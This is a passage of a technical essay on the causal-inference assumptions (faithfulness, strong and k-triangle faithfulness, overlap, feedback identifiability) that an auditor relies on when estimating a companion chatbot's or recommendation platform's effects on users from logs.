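A fixed threshold is stricter than it needs to be, because larger logs can detect weaker correlations. In 2007, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann proved a version in which the threshold falls as the sample grows. Their result concerns the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables and deletes a connection when it finds a set of other variables that brings the pair's partial correlation close enough to zero. It then infers the direction of some of the remaining arrows. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, restate the conditions for a sample of size n:

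- The variables have a joint normal distribution that is faithful to the graph.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The number of variables directly connected to any one variable grows no faster than n^(1−b), for some b above 0 and at most 1.
- Every nonzero partial correlation is at least c_n in size, where c_n shrinks no faster than n^(−d) for some d between 0 and b/2. All partial correlations also stay below some fixed number less than 1.

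The most favourable case is b = 1, where no variable has more than a fixed number of direct connections. The threshold may then shrink at any rate slower than 1/√n. For example, it could be n^(−0.4), which is 0.025 for 10,000 records and 0.004 for a million. Sampling error in a correlation is about 1/√n, so no method could reliably distinguish a correlation much smaller than that from zero.

Kalisch and Bühlmann assume that there are no hidden confounders. Colombo and colleagues later obtained a similar result for algorithms that allow hidden variables.

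### How many models the threshold excludes

The usual defence of faithfulness is that the models it excludes take up zero volume. Those excluded by strong faithfulness have a positive volume, and Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, set out to measure it. Their smallest example has three variables, which could stand for prior distress (X₁), chatbot use (X₂) and wellbeing (X₃), with all three in the log:

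X₁ = ε₁

X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂

X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃

The noise terms ε are independent with variance 1, and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so every model is a point in a cube. An arrow connects each pair of variables, so under faithfulness none of the correlations or partial correlations can be zero. There are six of them, and each is zero on one surface in the cube. Three of the surfaces are flat planes on which a coefficient is zero and an arrow is therefore missing. The other three are curved:

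- a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0, where distress and wellbeing are uncorrelated
- a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₁₂²a₂₃ = 0, where use and wellbeing are uncorrelated
- a₁₂ − a₁₃a₂₃ = 0, where distress and use are uncorrelated among people with the same wellbeing

One point on the second curved surface is a₁₂ = 0.5, a₁₃ = −0.5 and a₂₃ = 0.2. At this point, distress increases use and lowers wellbeing, and the chatbot's benefit exactly cancels the negative association that distress creates between use and wellbeing.

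A surface has no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes the models near it, which form a slab whose thickness depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the slabs around the three planes take up at least 27% of the cube, before counting the regions around the curved surfaces.

With more variables the excluded share rises quickly. Uhler and colleagues start with trees, graphs in which a single path connects any two variables. Nothing can cancel in a tree, so a model violates strong faithfulness only if some arrow, or a chain of arrows, is too weak. If the coefficients are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each one exceeds λ in size with probability 1 − λ. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, so the share of models that violate the assumption is at least

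1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

For any fixed λ, this approaches 100% as variables are added. With λ = 0.01, it is 63% for 100 variables and over 99% for 500.

Graphs with more than one path between variables do worse, because paths can cancel. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds for a single loop (ignoring the direction of the arrows) and for a graph in which one cause influences one outcome through many separate intermediates. The second resembles the chatbot, which could affect wellbeing through sleep, exercise, time with friends and so on. For ten variables their formulas give these minimum shares of violating models:

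| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One cause, eight intermediates, one outcome | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs of three, five and ten variables, drawing 10,000 graphs for each average number of connections. With ten variables and an average of only two connections per variable, nearly all models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did at λ = 0.001. Violations were more common in denser graphs.

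To check whether these failures involve only weak effects, and so matter little, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This reduced the failures a great deal for trees, somewhat less for single loops, and hardly at all for graphs with many intermediates, where strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones.

Letting the threshold shrink as the number of records grows does not solve the problem. Uhler and colleagues estimate that the PC algorithm needs a threshold of around √(d · log p / n), where d is the largest number of connections that any variable has, p is the number of variables, and n is the number of records. For ten variables with two connections each and a million records, that is about 0.002. This lies between two of the thresholds in the simulations, so one would expect between 70% and 90% of models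 to violate the assumption at that threshold.

These shares depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed, which nobody believes literally. Uhler and colleagues note that a distribution with more weak effects would raise the shares, because all the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, and that one with more strong effects would lower them. Strong faithfulness may also require far more than an auditor with a single question needs. For example, a near-cancellation between sleep and exercise does not necessarily spoil a conclusion about use and wellbeing. The geometric argument is therefore a strong objection to algorithms that try to learn a whole graph, but a weaker one to a finding about a particular arrow. It still refutes the claim that strong faithfulness is a harmless technical addition to faithfulness.

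### Allowing weak effects

Spirtes and Zhang accept that strong faithfulness is probably false in many fields, partly because it forbids weak effects. A weak arrow produces a small partial correlation somewhere, yet researchers commonly suppose that an outcome has many weak causes which they can safely ignore. Spirtes and Zhang therefore allow their method to miss arrows, provided that it estimates the strengths of effects accurately. For example, treating an effect of 0.001 as zero is an error of only 0.001.

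The assumption they propose, k-triangle-faithfulness, restricts only triangles, meaning sets of three variables X, Y and Z in which an arrow connects every pair. Let e(X, Z) be the strength of the arrow between X and Z, and let k be a fixed positive number. Then

|ρ(X, Z | W)| ≥ k · |e(X, Z)|

must hold for certain sets W of other variables. If Y is a common effect of X and Z, these are all the sets that include Y. Otherwise they are all the sets that leave Y out.

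In the chatbot's triangle, X is use, Z is wellbeing and Y is distress, a common cause of the two. The assumption requires the correlation between use and wellbeing, unadjusted for distress, to be at least k times the effect of use. The earlier near-cancellation had an effect of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.009, so it is excluded if k is above their ratio, 0.0125. The assumption allows an effect of 0.001 even if its correlation is a hundred times smaller than the thresholds discussed above, because the required correlation shrinks in proportion to the effect.

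Spirtes and Zhang pair the assumption with a cautious algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables, then remove a connection if the two variables are independent given some set of others. Treat the removed connections as only *apparently* absent.
2. Find each chain X–Y–Z in which X and Z are apparently unconnected. If X and Z are dependent given every set that includes Y, conclude that Y is their common effect. If they are dependent given every set that leaves Y out, conclude that it isn't. If neither holds, mark the chain as ambiguous.
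3. Resolve the ambiguous chains in every consistent way and check each resulting graph against the Markov assumption. If all of them pass, accept the missing connections as real. If any fails, answer "unknown" for every pair.
4. Where the directions of all the arrows at a variable are known, estimate the strengths of the arrows into it by regression. Answer "unknown" for the rest.

When the algorithm works from a sample, it also leaves a chain unclassified unless the partial correlations that should differ do so by a margin the user sets. At a given sample size, a wider margin produces more "unknown" answers and fewer errors. Spirtes and Zhang prove that the algorithm is uniformly consistent, counting an answer of "unknown" as no error. This means that for any tolerated error in the estimated strengths, the worst-case probability of exceeding it goes to zero as the sample grows.

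Because it is cautious, the algorithm may need to test every pair of variables given every set of the others, which for 30 variables comes to about 117 billion tests. Many of those tests condition on large sets, which makes them less likely to detect a real dependence. The proof also assumes that the number of variables is fixed and that no variable is almost fully predictable from the others.

The proof also assumes that the log contains every confounder, which is a more serious problem for the auditor. Spirtes and Zhang list the case with hidden confounders as an open problem. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes the assumption of no hidden confounders as inevitably violated, since nobody can always observe every variable.

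Even if the company had recorded distress, the algorithm would not help much. Distress, use and wellbeing form a complete triangle, and the strengths of its arrows cannot be identified without knowing the time order, so the correct answer for each is "unknown". If the auditor does know that distress came first and wellbeing last, an ordinary regression gives the effect of use, and as Uhler and colleagues point out for the same three-variable graph, faithfulness is no longer an issue. The k-triangle assumption is most useful for a log with many variables, few arrows, no hidden confounders and an unknown time order. A one-off survey might produce such data, but the companion chatbot does not.

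It is also unclear how often the assumption holds. Spirtes and Zhang do not claim that it is much more likely to be true than strong faithfulness, and they ask whether it too becomes improbable with many variables. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) bounds the volume of models that violate the assumption relative to the volume that violate strong faithfulness. The bound falls as k falls relative to λ, but it does not give an auditor a numerical value because it contains constants of a kind that Uhler and colleagues could not calculate.

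### Beyond normally distributed data

Most outcomes that interest an auditor are not normally distributed, and many are yes-or-no answers. Wang and Spirtes (2021), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects*, extended the approach to discrete variables and to continuous ones that lie between 0 and 1. A single coefficient cannot describe an arrow between such variables, so they define its strength as the largest change in the outcome's probability distribution from changing the cause while holding the outcome's other direct causes fixed. Their assumption is that the dependence in the data is at least a fixed fraction of this strength. In a later version, Wang requires this only for the values of the variables at which the dependence is greatest.

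Two further conditions replace normality. The first is smoothness, which means that the distribution of an outcome may change only slightly when the variables that predict it change slightly. Some such condition is needed because, as Shah and Peters showed, no valid test of conditional independence can detect any dependence without one. The second condition, which resembles overlap, is that every value of each variable must have at least some minimum probability, whatever the values of the others. Wang and Spirtes still assume there are no hidden confounders, and their algorithm sometimes returns "can't tell".

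### Systems that cancel effects by design

The volume argument depends on effect strengths coming from a smooth distribution, in which an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Such a distribution poorly describes a system whose designers want effects to cancel.

A thermostat is the standard example of effects that cancel. Cold weather cools a house and burning fuel warms it. On cold days the thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel, and if it works well, the indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees all winter. Someone who studied the records would find that the indoor temperature was unrelated to either the weather or the amount of fuel burned. If they assumed faithfulness, they would conclude that neither the weather nor the fuel affects the indoor temperature.

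The cancellation in a thermostat is also stable. If someone leaves a window open, the heating burns more fuel and the indoor temperature returns to 20 degrees. This undermines another defence of faithfulness, which Zhang and Spirtes attribute to Judea Pearl, that cancellations are unstable because a slight change in the strength of any effect destroys them. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) examines systems that violate faithfulness robustly in this way, and concludes that the usual methods of inferring causes from non-experimental data cannot be applied to them, however much one weakens the basic assumptions. For some of these systems, the evidence of a causal connection is that the outcome does *not* vary when an experimenter sets a variable to different values.

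Philosophers have raised similar doubts. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists Holly Andersen among the critics of faithfulness. Her 2013 paper is about when to expect violations and why they matter. Self-regulating systems are an obvious place to look for violations, and a deployed AI system with safeguards is one such system.

Suppose that the companion chatbot's company adds a safety feature under which a human counsellor checks in on users at higher risk. Heavy use increases the risk of harm, and each monthly check-in lowers it by five percentage points. In this invented example, the company has adjusted the number of check-ins until no group of users fares worse than another:

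| Daily use | Risk of harm without check-ins | Check-ins per month | Risk of harm with check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 1 | 5% |
| Heavy | 20% | 3 | 5% |

A company can produce this table without intending to mislead an auditor. If a team does its job well, monitoring harm by level of use and adding support wherever harm is highest, the log will have 5% of users coming to harm at each level of use.

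Whether use affects harm depends on what triggers the check-ins. If use triggers them, a light user who becomes a heavy user receives three check-ins a month and remains at 5%. An auditor who reports "no effect" is right about the chatbot as deployed, but if the company removed the check-ins, heavy users' risk would rise to 20%. Now suppose the company instead assigns check-ins using a questionnaire from registration, and people with high scores happen to become the heavy users. A light user who becomes a heavy user then gets no additional check-ins, and their risk rises from 5% to 20%. Use now raises risk by 15 percentage points, but the log of use and harm is the same as in the first case.

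In both versions, users with three check-ins a month come to harm as often as users with none. An auditor relying on faithfulness would conclude that the check-ins do nothing, even though they prevent three quarters of the harm among heavy users.

Real safeguards are less precise than this, but the auditor would still struggle to detect an effect that nearly cancels. If heavy users came to harm at a rate of 5.1% and light users at 5.0%, faithfulness would hold, but the auditor would need about 750,000 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. Strong faithfulness with a reasonable threshold would exclude this case, but the company would have built a system that violates that assumption, and a more effective safeguard would violate it more severely.

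### When the data can expose a cancellation

An auditor can sometimes check for cancellations instead of assuming there are none. Faithfulness implies that some causal graph accounts for exactly the independences in the data. If no graph does, then faithfulness has failed, and an auditor with enough data could find this out. Spirtes and Zhang report from their earlier work that every violation is detectable in this sense, provided that there are no violations of a particular kind within triangles and that the true graph has no superfluous arrows. Their algorithm applies this idea when it marks a chain as ambiguous, because the independences there are inconsistent with one another.

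Unfortunately, the safety feature creates a triangle of use, check-ins and harm. Suppose the log includes the check-ins, and their number varies a little among people with the same level of use. Use then predicts check-ins, and check-ins predict harm. Use does not predict harm overall, but it does among people with the same number of check-ins. The same independences would hold if neither use nor check-ins affected harm, and a hidden trait such as impulsiveness affected both how many check-ins people received and how likely they were to come to harm. A graph with that hidden trait fits the data perfectly, so the auditor has no sign that anything has cancelled.

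If the auditor could rule out hidden confounders and knew that check-ins came before harm, every graph that fit the data would have an arrow from use to harm, which would reveal the cancellation. A simple comparison would also reveal it, because heavy users who had missed a check-in would come to harm more often than those who had not. It is therefore important that the log records what the safeguard did and that this varies among heavy users. If they all received exactly three check-ins, the auditor could not make the comparison.

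*Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (2023) finds a similar limit, offering tests that detect some violations of faithfulness but not all. It also notes that violations tend to occur together, because one unfaithful mechanism can cause several. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) has a more encouraging result for processes that unfold over time, based on whether the past of one process helps to predict the next step of another. In this setting, every failure of faithfulness is detectable with unlimited data if the Markov assumption holds and the graph has no superfluous arrows. This gives some reason to prefer time-stamped logs to yearly totals, though the result does not include the sample size needed.

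Effects can also disappear without any cancellation between paths. Suppose the chatbot helps lonely people and harms everyone else by the same amount, and half of the population is lonely. The average effect is zero, so use appears unrelated to wellbeing even though it affects everyone. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* studies such relationships, in which the influence of two causes can be seen only when they are considered together. Its assumption makes it possible to detect these relationships and, under certain conditions, to recover part of the graph. An auditor can look for such patterns by examining groups of users separately, but only if the log identifies those groups.

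### Choosing between assumptions

An auditor can assume faithfulness, strong faithfulness, k-triangle-faithfulness or one of several other variants, but has no obvious way to choose among them. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that the researchers who develop these methods have the same problem. The paper says that the field has many assumptions and algorithms but no shared standards for comparing them, and that it tends to justify an assumption by the theorems it makes possible.

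Their main example is faithfulness itself. One could instead assume *covariance-faithfulness*, which concerns only correlations: whenever a partial correlation is zero, the graph must explain why. For normally distributed data the two assumptions are the same, but in general neither implies the other. Kugler and colleagues give the model

X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃,

where X₁ and the noise terms N₂ and N₃ are independent, have variance 1 and are not normally distributed. X₂ affects X₃, yet their correlation is exactly zero, so covariance-faithfulness fails. X₂ and X₃ are nevertheless dependent, in a way that a correlation does not measure, and faithfulness holds. A second example has the opposite result. Kugler and colleagues find no principled reason why faithfulness became the standard assumption while covariance-faithfulness received little attention, since the classical volume argument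 supports both equally.

They also criticize both kinds of consistency. Pointwise consistency is so weak that any method can achieve it by running a consistent algorithm alongside its own and keeping whichever answer scores better. Uniform consistency is more valuable, but it depends on assumptions, such as strong faithfulness, that are difficult to test.

Simulated benchmarks do not show whether causal effects nearly cancel in practice, because their designers choose which assumptions hold. Kugler and colleagues generated random graphs with 50 variables and 1,000 records. FLOP, an algorithm that uses only correlations, recovered the arrows more accurately than DirectLiNGAM, even though the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and FLOP is not guaranteed to find the direction of every arrow. DirectLiNGAM did better on simple chains of variables. FLOP also became much less accurate as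 the graphs became denser. Kugler and colleagues connect this to strong faithfulness, because individual partial correlations tend to be smaller when each variable has more causes. They recommend weakening assumptions step by step to see where each method breaks. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for time-series methods, does this for faithfulness by making two paths cancel more and more closely.

I find the complaint persuasive, and it applies more strongly to an audit than to academic research. Kugler and colleagues deliberately consider only the easier case with no hidden confounders. The auditor of the companion chatbot cannot assume there are none, and cannot learn λ or k from the log either. An auditor who relies on strong faithfulness should at least state the threshold, the number of records it requires and when the assumption would fail. It would fail, for example, if a safeguard gave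 more support to users at higher risk, and the auditor would have to ask the engineers who built the chatbot whether it has one.

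## Using knowledge of how the system makes its decisions

The theorems of Robins and colleagues allow for any hidden cause that could influence both use and wellbeing. An auditor who studies the system's own actions can often rule out such causes. Timestamps show whether a reply came before or after a change in mood. And because a program chose the reply, only the program's inputs could have influenced the choice.

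Suppose an algorithm receives recorded inputs x about a person and takes an action u with a probability that depends only on x. Among people with the same x, the action is then unrelated to everything else about them, including how they would have fared with a different action. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) builds a general method on this fact, treating algorithmic decisions as natural experiments.

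The companion chatbot's replies fit this description if the log contains every input, including the system's memories of the user and the company's standing instructions. The argument does not apply to the effect of using the chatbot, which depends on people's own decisions.

Knowing how the system makes its decisions also doesn't tell the auditor how people act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that risk predictions often only inform a decision that someone else makes. Suppose the chatbot flags a user as at risk and a counsellor then decides whether to check in. The log contains everything that influenced the flag, but not everything that influenced the counsellor. The auditor can study how flagging affects users, but to learn how the check-ins affect them, the auditor must also assume that a flag affects users only by prompting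 a check-in.

### Overlap and deterministic rules

Even if the log contains every input, the auditor needs overlap. Let e(x) be the propensity, the probability that the system takes a given action when its inputs are x. Overlap means that 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x that occurs.

That is enough to make the average effect identifiable, but not enough for an error bound at a stated sample size. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain that uniform guarantees at the usual rate need *strict* overlap, which sets a floor η under the propensity:

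η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η, for some fixed η above 0.

The reason is the variance of the estimate. Unless the auditor makes assumptions about how outcomes depend on x, the variance in large samples is at least 1/n times the average over x of

v₁(x)/e(x) + v₀(x)/(1 − e(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)².

Here v₁(x) and v₀(x) are the variances of the outcome with and without the action, τ(x) is the effect for people with inputs x, and τ is the average effect. If the chatbot suggests calling a friend in half of all conversations, the first term is 2v₁. If it does so in one conversation in a thousand, the term is 1,000v₁, and the auditor may need hundreds of times as many records. Unless the propensity has a positive lower bound, the variance can be arbitrarily large, so no single sample size works for every system.

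A deterministic rule is the extreme case, because its propensities are all 0 or 1. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study systems whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender's estimate of default risk sets the interest rate, and a higher rate makes default more likely. The system predicts f(x) from inputs x, and M(x, p) is the average outcome people with inputs x would have if someone set their prediction to p. They prove that if f is deterministic and predictions affect outcomes, M is not identifiable without further assumptions.

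The proof needs only one alternative to M, the function h(x, p) = M(x, f(x)). Because h ignores p, changing the prediction would change nothing under h. Every record in the log has p = f(x), so h and M agree on all of them. They differ only on predictions the system never made, which are the ones the auditor is asking about. If the chatbot suggests calling a friend whenever a user writes about loneliness, and never otherwise, the log cannot separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of being lonely. A longer log would not help, because the suggestion and loneliness would still always appear together.

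The obvious remedy is some randomness in the outputs. Without it, an auditor can still make progress by assuming something about the shape of the relationships. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is αx + βp on average and the system predicts p = γx² + ξx. Substituting the second into the first gives

(α + βξ)x + βγx².

The auditor knows γ and ξ from the system. If γ is not zero, the auditor can learn β, the effect of the prediction, from the curvature in the log. If γ is zero, the auditor can learn only the sum α + βξ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that this approach could often work, because machine-learning models tend to be more complex than the relationships they act on. Its weak point is the assumption that x's own effect on the outcome is linear. If that effect is also curved, the auditor will wrongly attribute the curvature to the system and will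 be unable to detect the mistake from the log.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many systems turn a score into a yes-or-no action. Suppose the chatbot displays a helpline number whenever its distress score for a user exceeds 0.7. Users who score 0.699 and 0.701 are practically alike, but only the second group sees the helpline number. If nothing else changes abruptly at 0.7, the message caused any jump in later wellbeing at that point. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

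Real systems rarely have a single score with a visible cut-off, and the boundary between one action and another may depend on hundreds of variables. With Narita and Yata's method, the auditor can avoid finding this boundary by running the algorithm on many simulated inputs close to each real one and recording how often it takes the action. As the simulated inputs get closer to the real one, this frequency approaches what they call the approximate propensity score. The effect at a given input is identifiable exactly when its score is strictly between 0 and 1, which for a deterministic rule happens only on the boundary.

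Narita and Yata applied the method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a formula. Eligible hospitals received about $14 million more on average. An ordinary regression suggested that each additional $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After controlling for the approximate propensity score, they estimated between 1.03 and 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and concluded that the money had little or no effect.

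This design works well when the borderline cases are the ones that matter, which they probably aren't in the helpline example. An auditor would worry most about users who score 0.95, all of whom see the helpline number, and the comparison at 0.7 applies to them only if the effect is the same at every level of distress. Records far from the boundary also contribute nothing, so only a small part of a very large log may be useful.

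### Why long histories make it worse

A chatbot's inputs include the whole conversation and whatever it remembers from earlier ones. Leaving out part of this history could omit a confounder, but including all of it makes the action easier to predict, which reduces overlap. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap becomes more restrictive as the number of recorded features p grows.

Suppose the chatbot takes each of two actions half of the time, with η = 0.1, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Their bound then limits the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over all features, to

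√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p ≈ 2.67/√p.

This bound is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested calling a friend would have to look almost the same, on the average feature, as those in which it invited the user to keep talking. A system built to respond to what people write is unlikely to meet this requirement. The bound is looser when the features are strongly correlated. Strict overlap is also easier to defend when the action depends only on a short summary of the history, because strict overlap for the summary then guarantees it for the whole history.

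An auditor can test for weak overlap by training a classifier to predict the action from the history. Under strict overlap, no classifier can have an accuracy above 1 − η, so 99% accuracy means η is at most 0.01. A common response is to discard the records with extreme propensities, but D'Amour and colleagues show that this can discard nearly all the records. With 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the records can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and an estimate from those records applies only to the people in them.

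Cheng and colleagues observed the same pattern in real data on avocado prices and sales in two US regions. They classed prices and sales as high or low and tried to estimate demand at a high price, adjusting for past sales. When they used three past periods, every sales history in the data had occurred at least once with a high price. With five periods, 5 of the 31 histories had never occurred with a high price. With nine periods, 73 of the 145 histories never had, and those 73 made up 26% of the data.

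### Learning from shocks to consumption

Cheng and colleagues propose a way to do without randomness in the system's actions. Their auditor wants to know the steerability of consumption, the difference that a platform's actions make to what people consume, which also bears on how much power the platform has over its users. They model the user and the platform as responding to each other over time:

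xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

On a video platform, xₜ could be the hours a user spends on each kind of video in week t, together with any measured confounders, and uₜ could be the number of videos of each kind that the platform recommends. The function f represents habit, and g represents the platform's effect, which the auditor wants to learn. The term ξₜ represents outside influences such as news. In the second equation, h is the platform's response to current viewing, and r is what it carries over from its previous recommendations. That equation has no random term, so the platform can be deterministic.

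In this model, anything that happened before last week affects this week's viewing only through last week's viewing and recommendations. The auditor therefore has to adjust only for xₜ₋₁, and needs overlap only between xₜ₋₁ and uₜ₋₁. Among users who watched the same amount last week, every level of recommendation must be possible. Cheng and colleagues obtain this from two conditions:

- **Consumption shock.** The outside influence ξₜ has a positive probability density everywhere, so it can push viewing to any level. In one of their examples, a rise in the price of Bitcoin leads many more people to watch cryptocurrency videos.
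- **Responsive platform action.** This week's viewing must leave a trace in next week's recommendations through the platform's memory. Formally, r(h(y) + c), as a function of current viewing y, must be able to reach every possible action for any carried-over amount c. It must also be smooth, with a matrix of derivatives that always has full rank. An auditor who knows enough about the platform's design can check this.

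Shocks in two consecutive weeks are provably enough to identify the effect. Suppose we want to measure how recommendations in week 1 affect viewing in week 2. A shock in week 0 leads some users to watch more cryptocurrency videos, and the platform recommends more of them. Because the platform has a memory, some of the increase in recommendations persists into week 1. A second shock in week 1 changes viewing again, so that some users who were affected in week 0 now watch exactly as much as others who were not. These users have the same viewing in week 1 but different recommendations, so any average difference in their viewing in week 2 is caused by the recommendations.

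One shock is not enough in general. Without the shock in week 0, users with the same starting point all carry over the same recommendations, so their recommendations in week 1 depend only on their viewing that week, and overlap fails. Without the shock in week 1, viewing and recommendations that week both follow from viewing in week 0, so the auditor cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. In linear models, a single shock can be enough if the auditor has a longer record of each user.

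Recommendations in week 1 depend on both x₁ and u₀, but the method adjusts only for x₁, because adjusting for both would leave no variation to learn from. Leaving out u₀ is legitimate only if whatever made it differ between users has no other route to viewing in week 2. This is an assumption about users, so knowledge of the platform cannot establish it. Users' shocks must be independent from week to week, and their habits must depend only on the previous week. If the price of Bitcoin stays high for a month, the same people may keep watching cryptocurrency videos whatever the platform recommends, and the auditor has a hidden confounder again.

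Cheng and colleagues tested how much such violations matter by simulating 256 short histories in which earlier events also had a direct influence. They compared their estimator with one that adjusted for the full history. When the additional influences were no stronger than the modelled ones, their estimator was more accurate once viewing and recommendations had eight or more dimensions each. When the additional influences were at least ten times as strong, that threshold rose to about 77. A somewhat wrong model can therefore give more accurate estimates than an adjustment that needs more data than is available, although an auditor with a real log won't know how wrong the model is.

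### Habit and platform effect in a single number

A version with one kind of video shows what the platform's memory contributes. Let

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ,

where a is the strength of habit and b is the platform's effect. Suppose first that the platform always recommends as much as the user has just watched, so uₜ = xₜ. Then

xₜ = (a + b)·xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, viewing in one week predicts viewing in the next with a coefficient of 0.8. The same is true if a = 0.8 and b = 0, when the platform has no effect at all. The two cases produce identical logs, even with a shock every week and unlimited data. If the platform recommends c times current viewing, the auditor learns only a + bc. Engineers have long known this limit. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) makes the same point for systems with many variables: under an exactly known linear feedback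 rule, many different combinations of the system's own dynamics and the controller's effect fit the same behaviour. (A controller that cancels habit completely, as a thermostat cancels the weather, is the special case a + bc = 0.)

Now give the platform a weak memory, so that uₜ = xₜ + d·uₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives

xₜ = (a + b)·xₜ₋₁ + bd·uₜ₋₂ + ξₜ.

A regression now estimates two coefficients, a + b and bd. The recorded actions follow the rule exactly, so the auditor can read d from the log and divide bd by d to get b, the platform's effect. The effect is identifiable whenever d is not zero. But the sampling error in bd shrinks as 1/√n, and dividing by d multiplies that error by 1/d. Keeping the error in b constant therefore requires a sample that grows as 1/d².

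Suppose the auditor follows n users for three weeks, starting from zero, with independent shocks of standard deviation 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, detecting the platform's effect at the 5% level with 80% power takes roughly 143/d² users:

| Strength of the platform's memory (d) | Users needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 million |
| 0.001 | 140 million |
| 0 | No number is enough |

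Cheng and colleagues' error bound for the general linear model behaves the same way. It contains the square of a ratio whose denominator is proportional to d in the one-variable case.

The auditor therefore has pointwise consistency for every nonzero d, but no single sample size works for all of them, because the uniform guarantee fails near d = 0. The auditor is still better off than one who relies on strong faithfulness, because d is a property of the platform that the auditor can look up, whereas the threshold λ in that assumption is a fact about the world that the log does not reveal. Knowing d, the auditor can calculate how many users are needed for the smallest effect of interest and decline to give an estimate if the log is too short.

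A small d also magnifies any error in the model. Suppose viewing two weeks ago has a small direct influence of 0.01 on viewing today, which the model omits. With d = 0.01, the coefficient that should be bd = 0.003 becomes 0.013. Dividing by d, the auditor reports a platform effect of 1.3 instead of 0.3. If the platform had no effect at all, the auditor would report 1.0. More data would narrow the interval around these estimates but would not remove the error.

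Small values of d may be common. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a system decides how many ads to show by moving part of the way from its previous number towards a number based on the user's latest clicks. The further it moves, the less the result depends on the previous number, and if it moves the whole way, d = 0. To justify assuming that platforms depend only on the recent past, Cheng and colleagues note that companies retrain their models daily or even hourly. If the auditor's data are weekly, such frequent retraining could erase most of the memory that the method needs.

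### Google's within-version estimator

When a company releases a new version of a language model to everyone at once, no group of users remains unexposed, and advertising, press coverage and seasonal demand change at the same time. Companies are often unwilling to keep some users on an old model for comparison. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a paper from Google, Tribbia (2026) proposes using the fact that new versions improve more at some tasks than at others. A programmer and a novelist who use the same version therefore experience different quality.

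For user i in week t, the estimator calculates

Qᵢₜ = Σ wᵢ꜀ · q꜀ᵥ,

where the sum runs over task categories c, wᵢ꜀ is the share of the user's activity in that category, and q꜀ᵥ is the quality that human raters gave the current version v for it. It then subtracts the average for the version, so that it compares only people using the same one. The shares come from the first seven weeks and stay frozen afterwards. Otherwise a user who moved towards tasks at which the model had improved would raise their own score, and the auditor would confuse a response to quality with its cause. Finally, a regression relates the score to engagement, with terms for the version, the week, the type of subscription, earlier engagement and the individual user.

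The quality ratings and release dates are knowledge about the system, but the differences between users come from the tasks they choose. Logging all of the model's inputs therefore doesn't rule out hidden confounders here. Tribbia has to assume that, after these adjustments, nothing unobserved influences both the choice of tasks and engagement. Even with frozen shares, this assumption could fail if, as in the paper's example, software engineers' engagement followed a different trend from creative writers' for reasons unrelated to the model.

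Tribbia tested the estimator only on synthetic data, simulating 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions and fitting the model to a subsample of 2,000 users. The true effect on active days was 1.0. The estimate was 0.88, and its 95% interval (0.79 to 0.96) excluded the true effect. Omitting the version terms lowered the estimate to 0.63, and using current instead of frozen shares lowered it to 0.62, so both features of the design reduced the error. Tribbia attributes the remaining shortfall to noise in the measured shares, and a standard correction for that noise raised the estimate to 1.02.

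The same correction made the estimates for the other two outcomes worse. For session duration, where the true effect was 0.40, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459. For the risk of users leaving, where the true effect was −0.60, it moved the estimate from −0.82 to −0.95. Tribbia attributes the differences to the kind of measurement error and the form of each model, and advises against applying the correction blindly. With real data, an auditor would have no true value to check the corrected estimate against.

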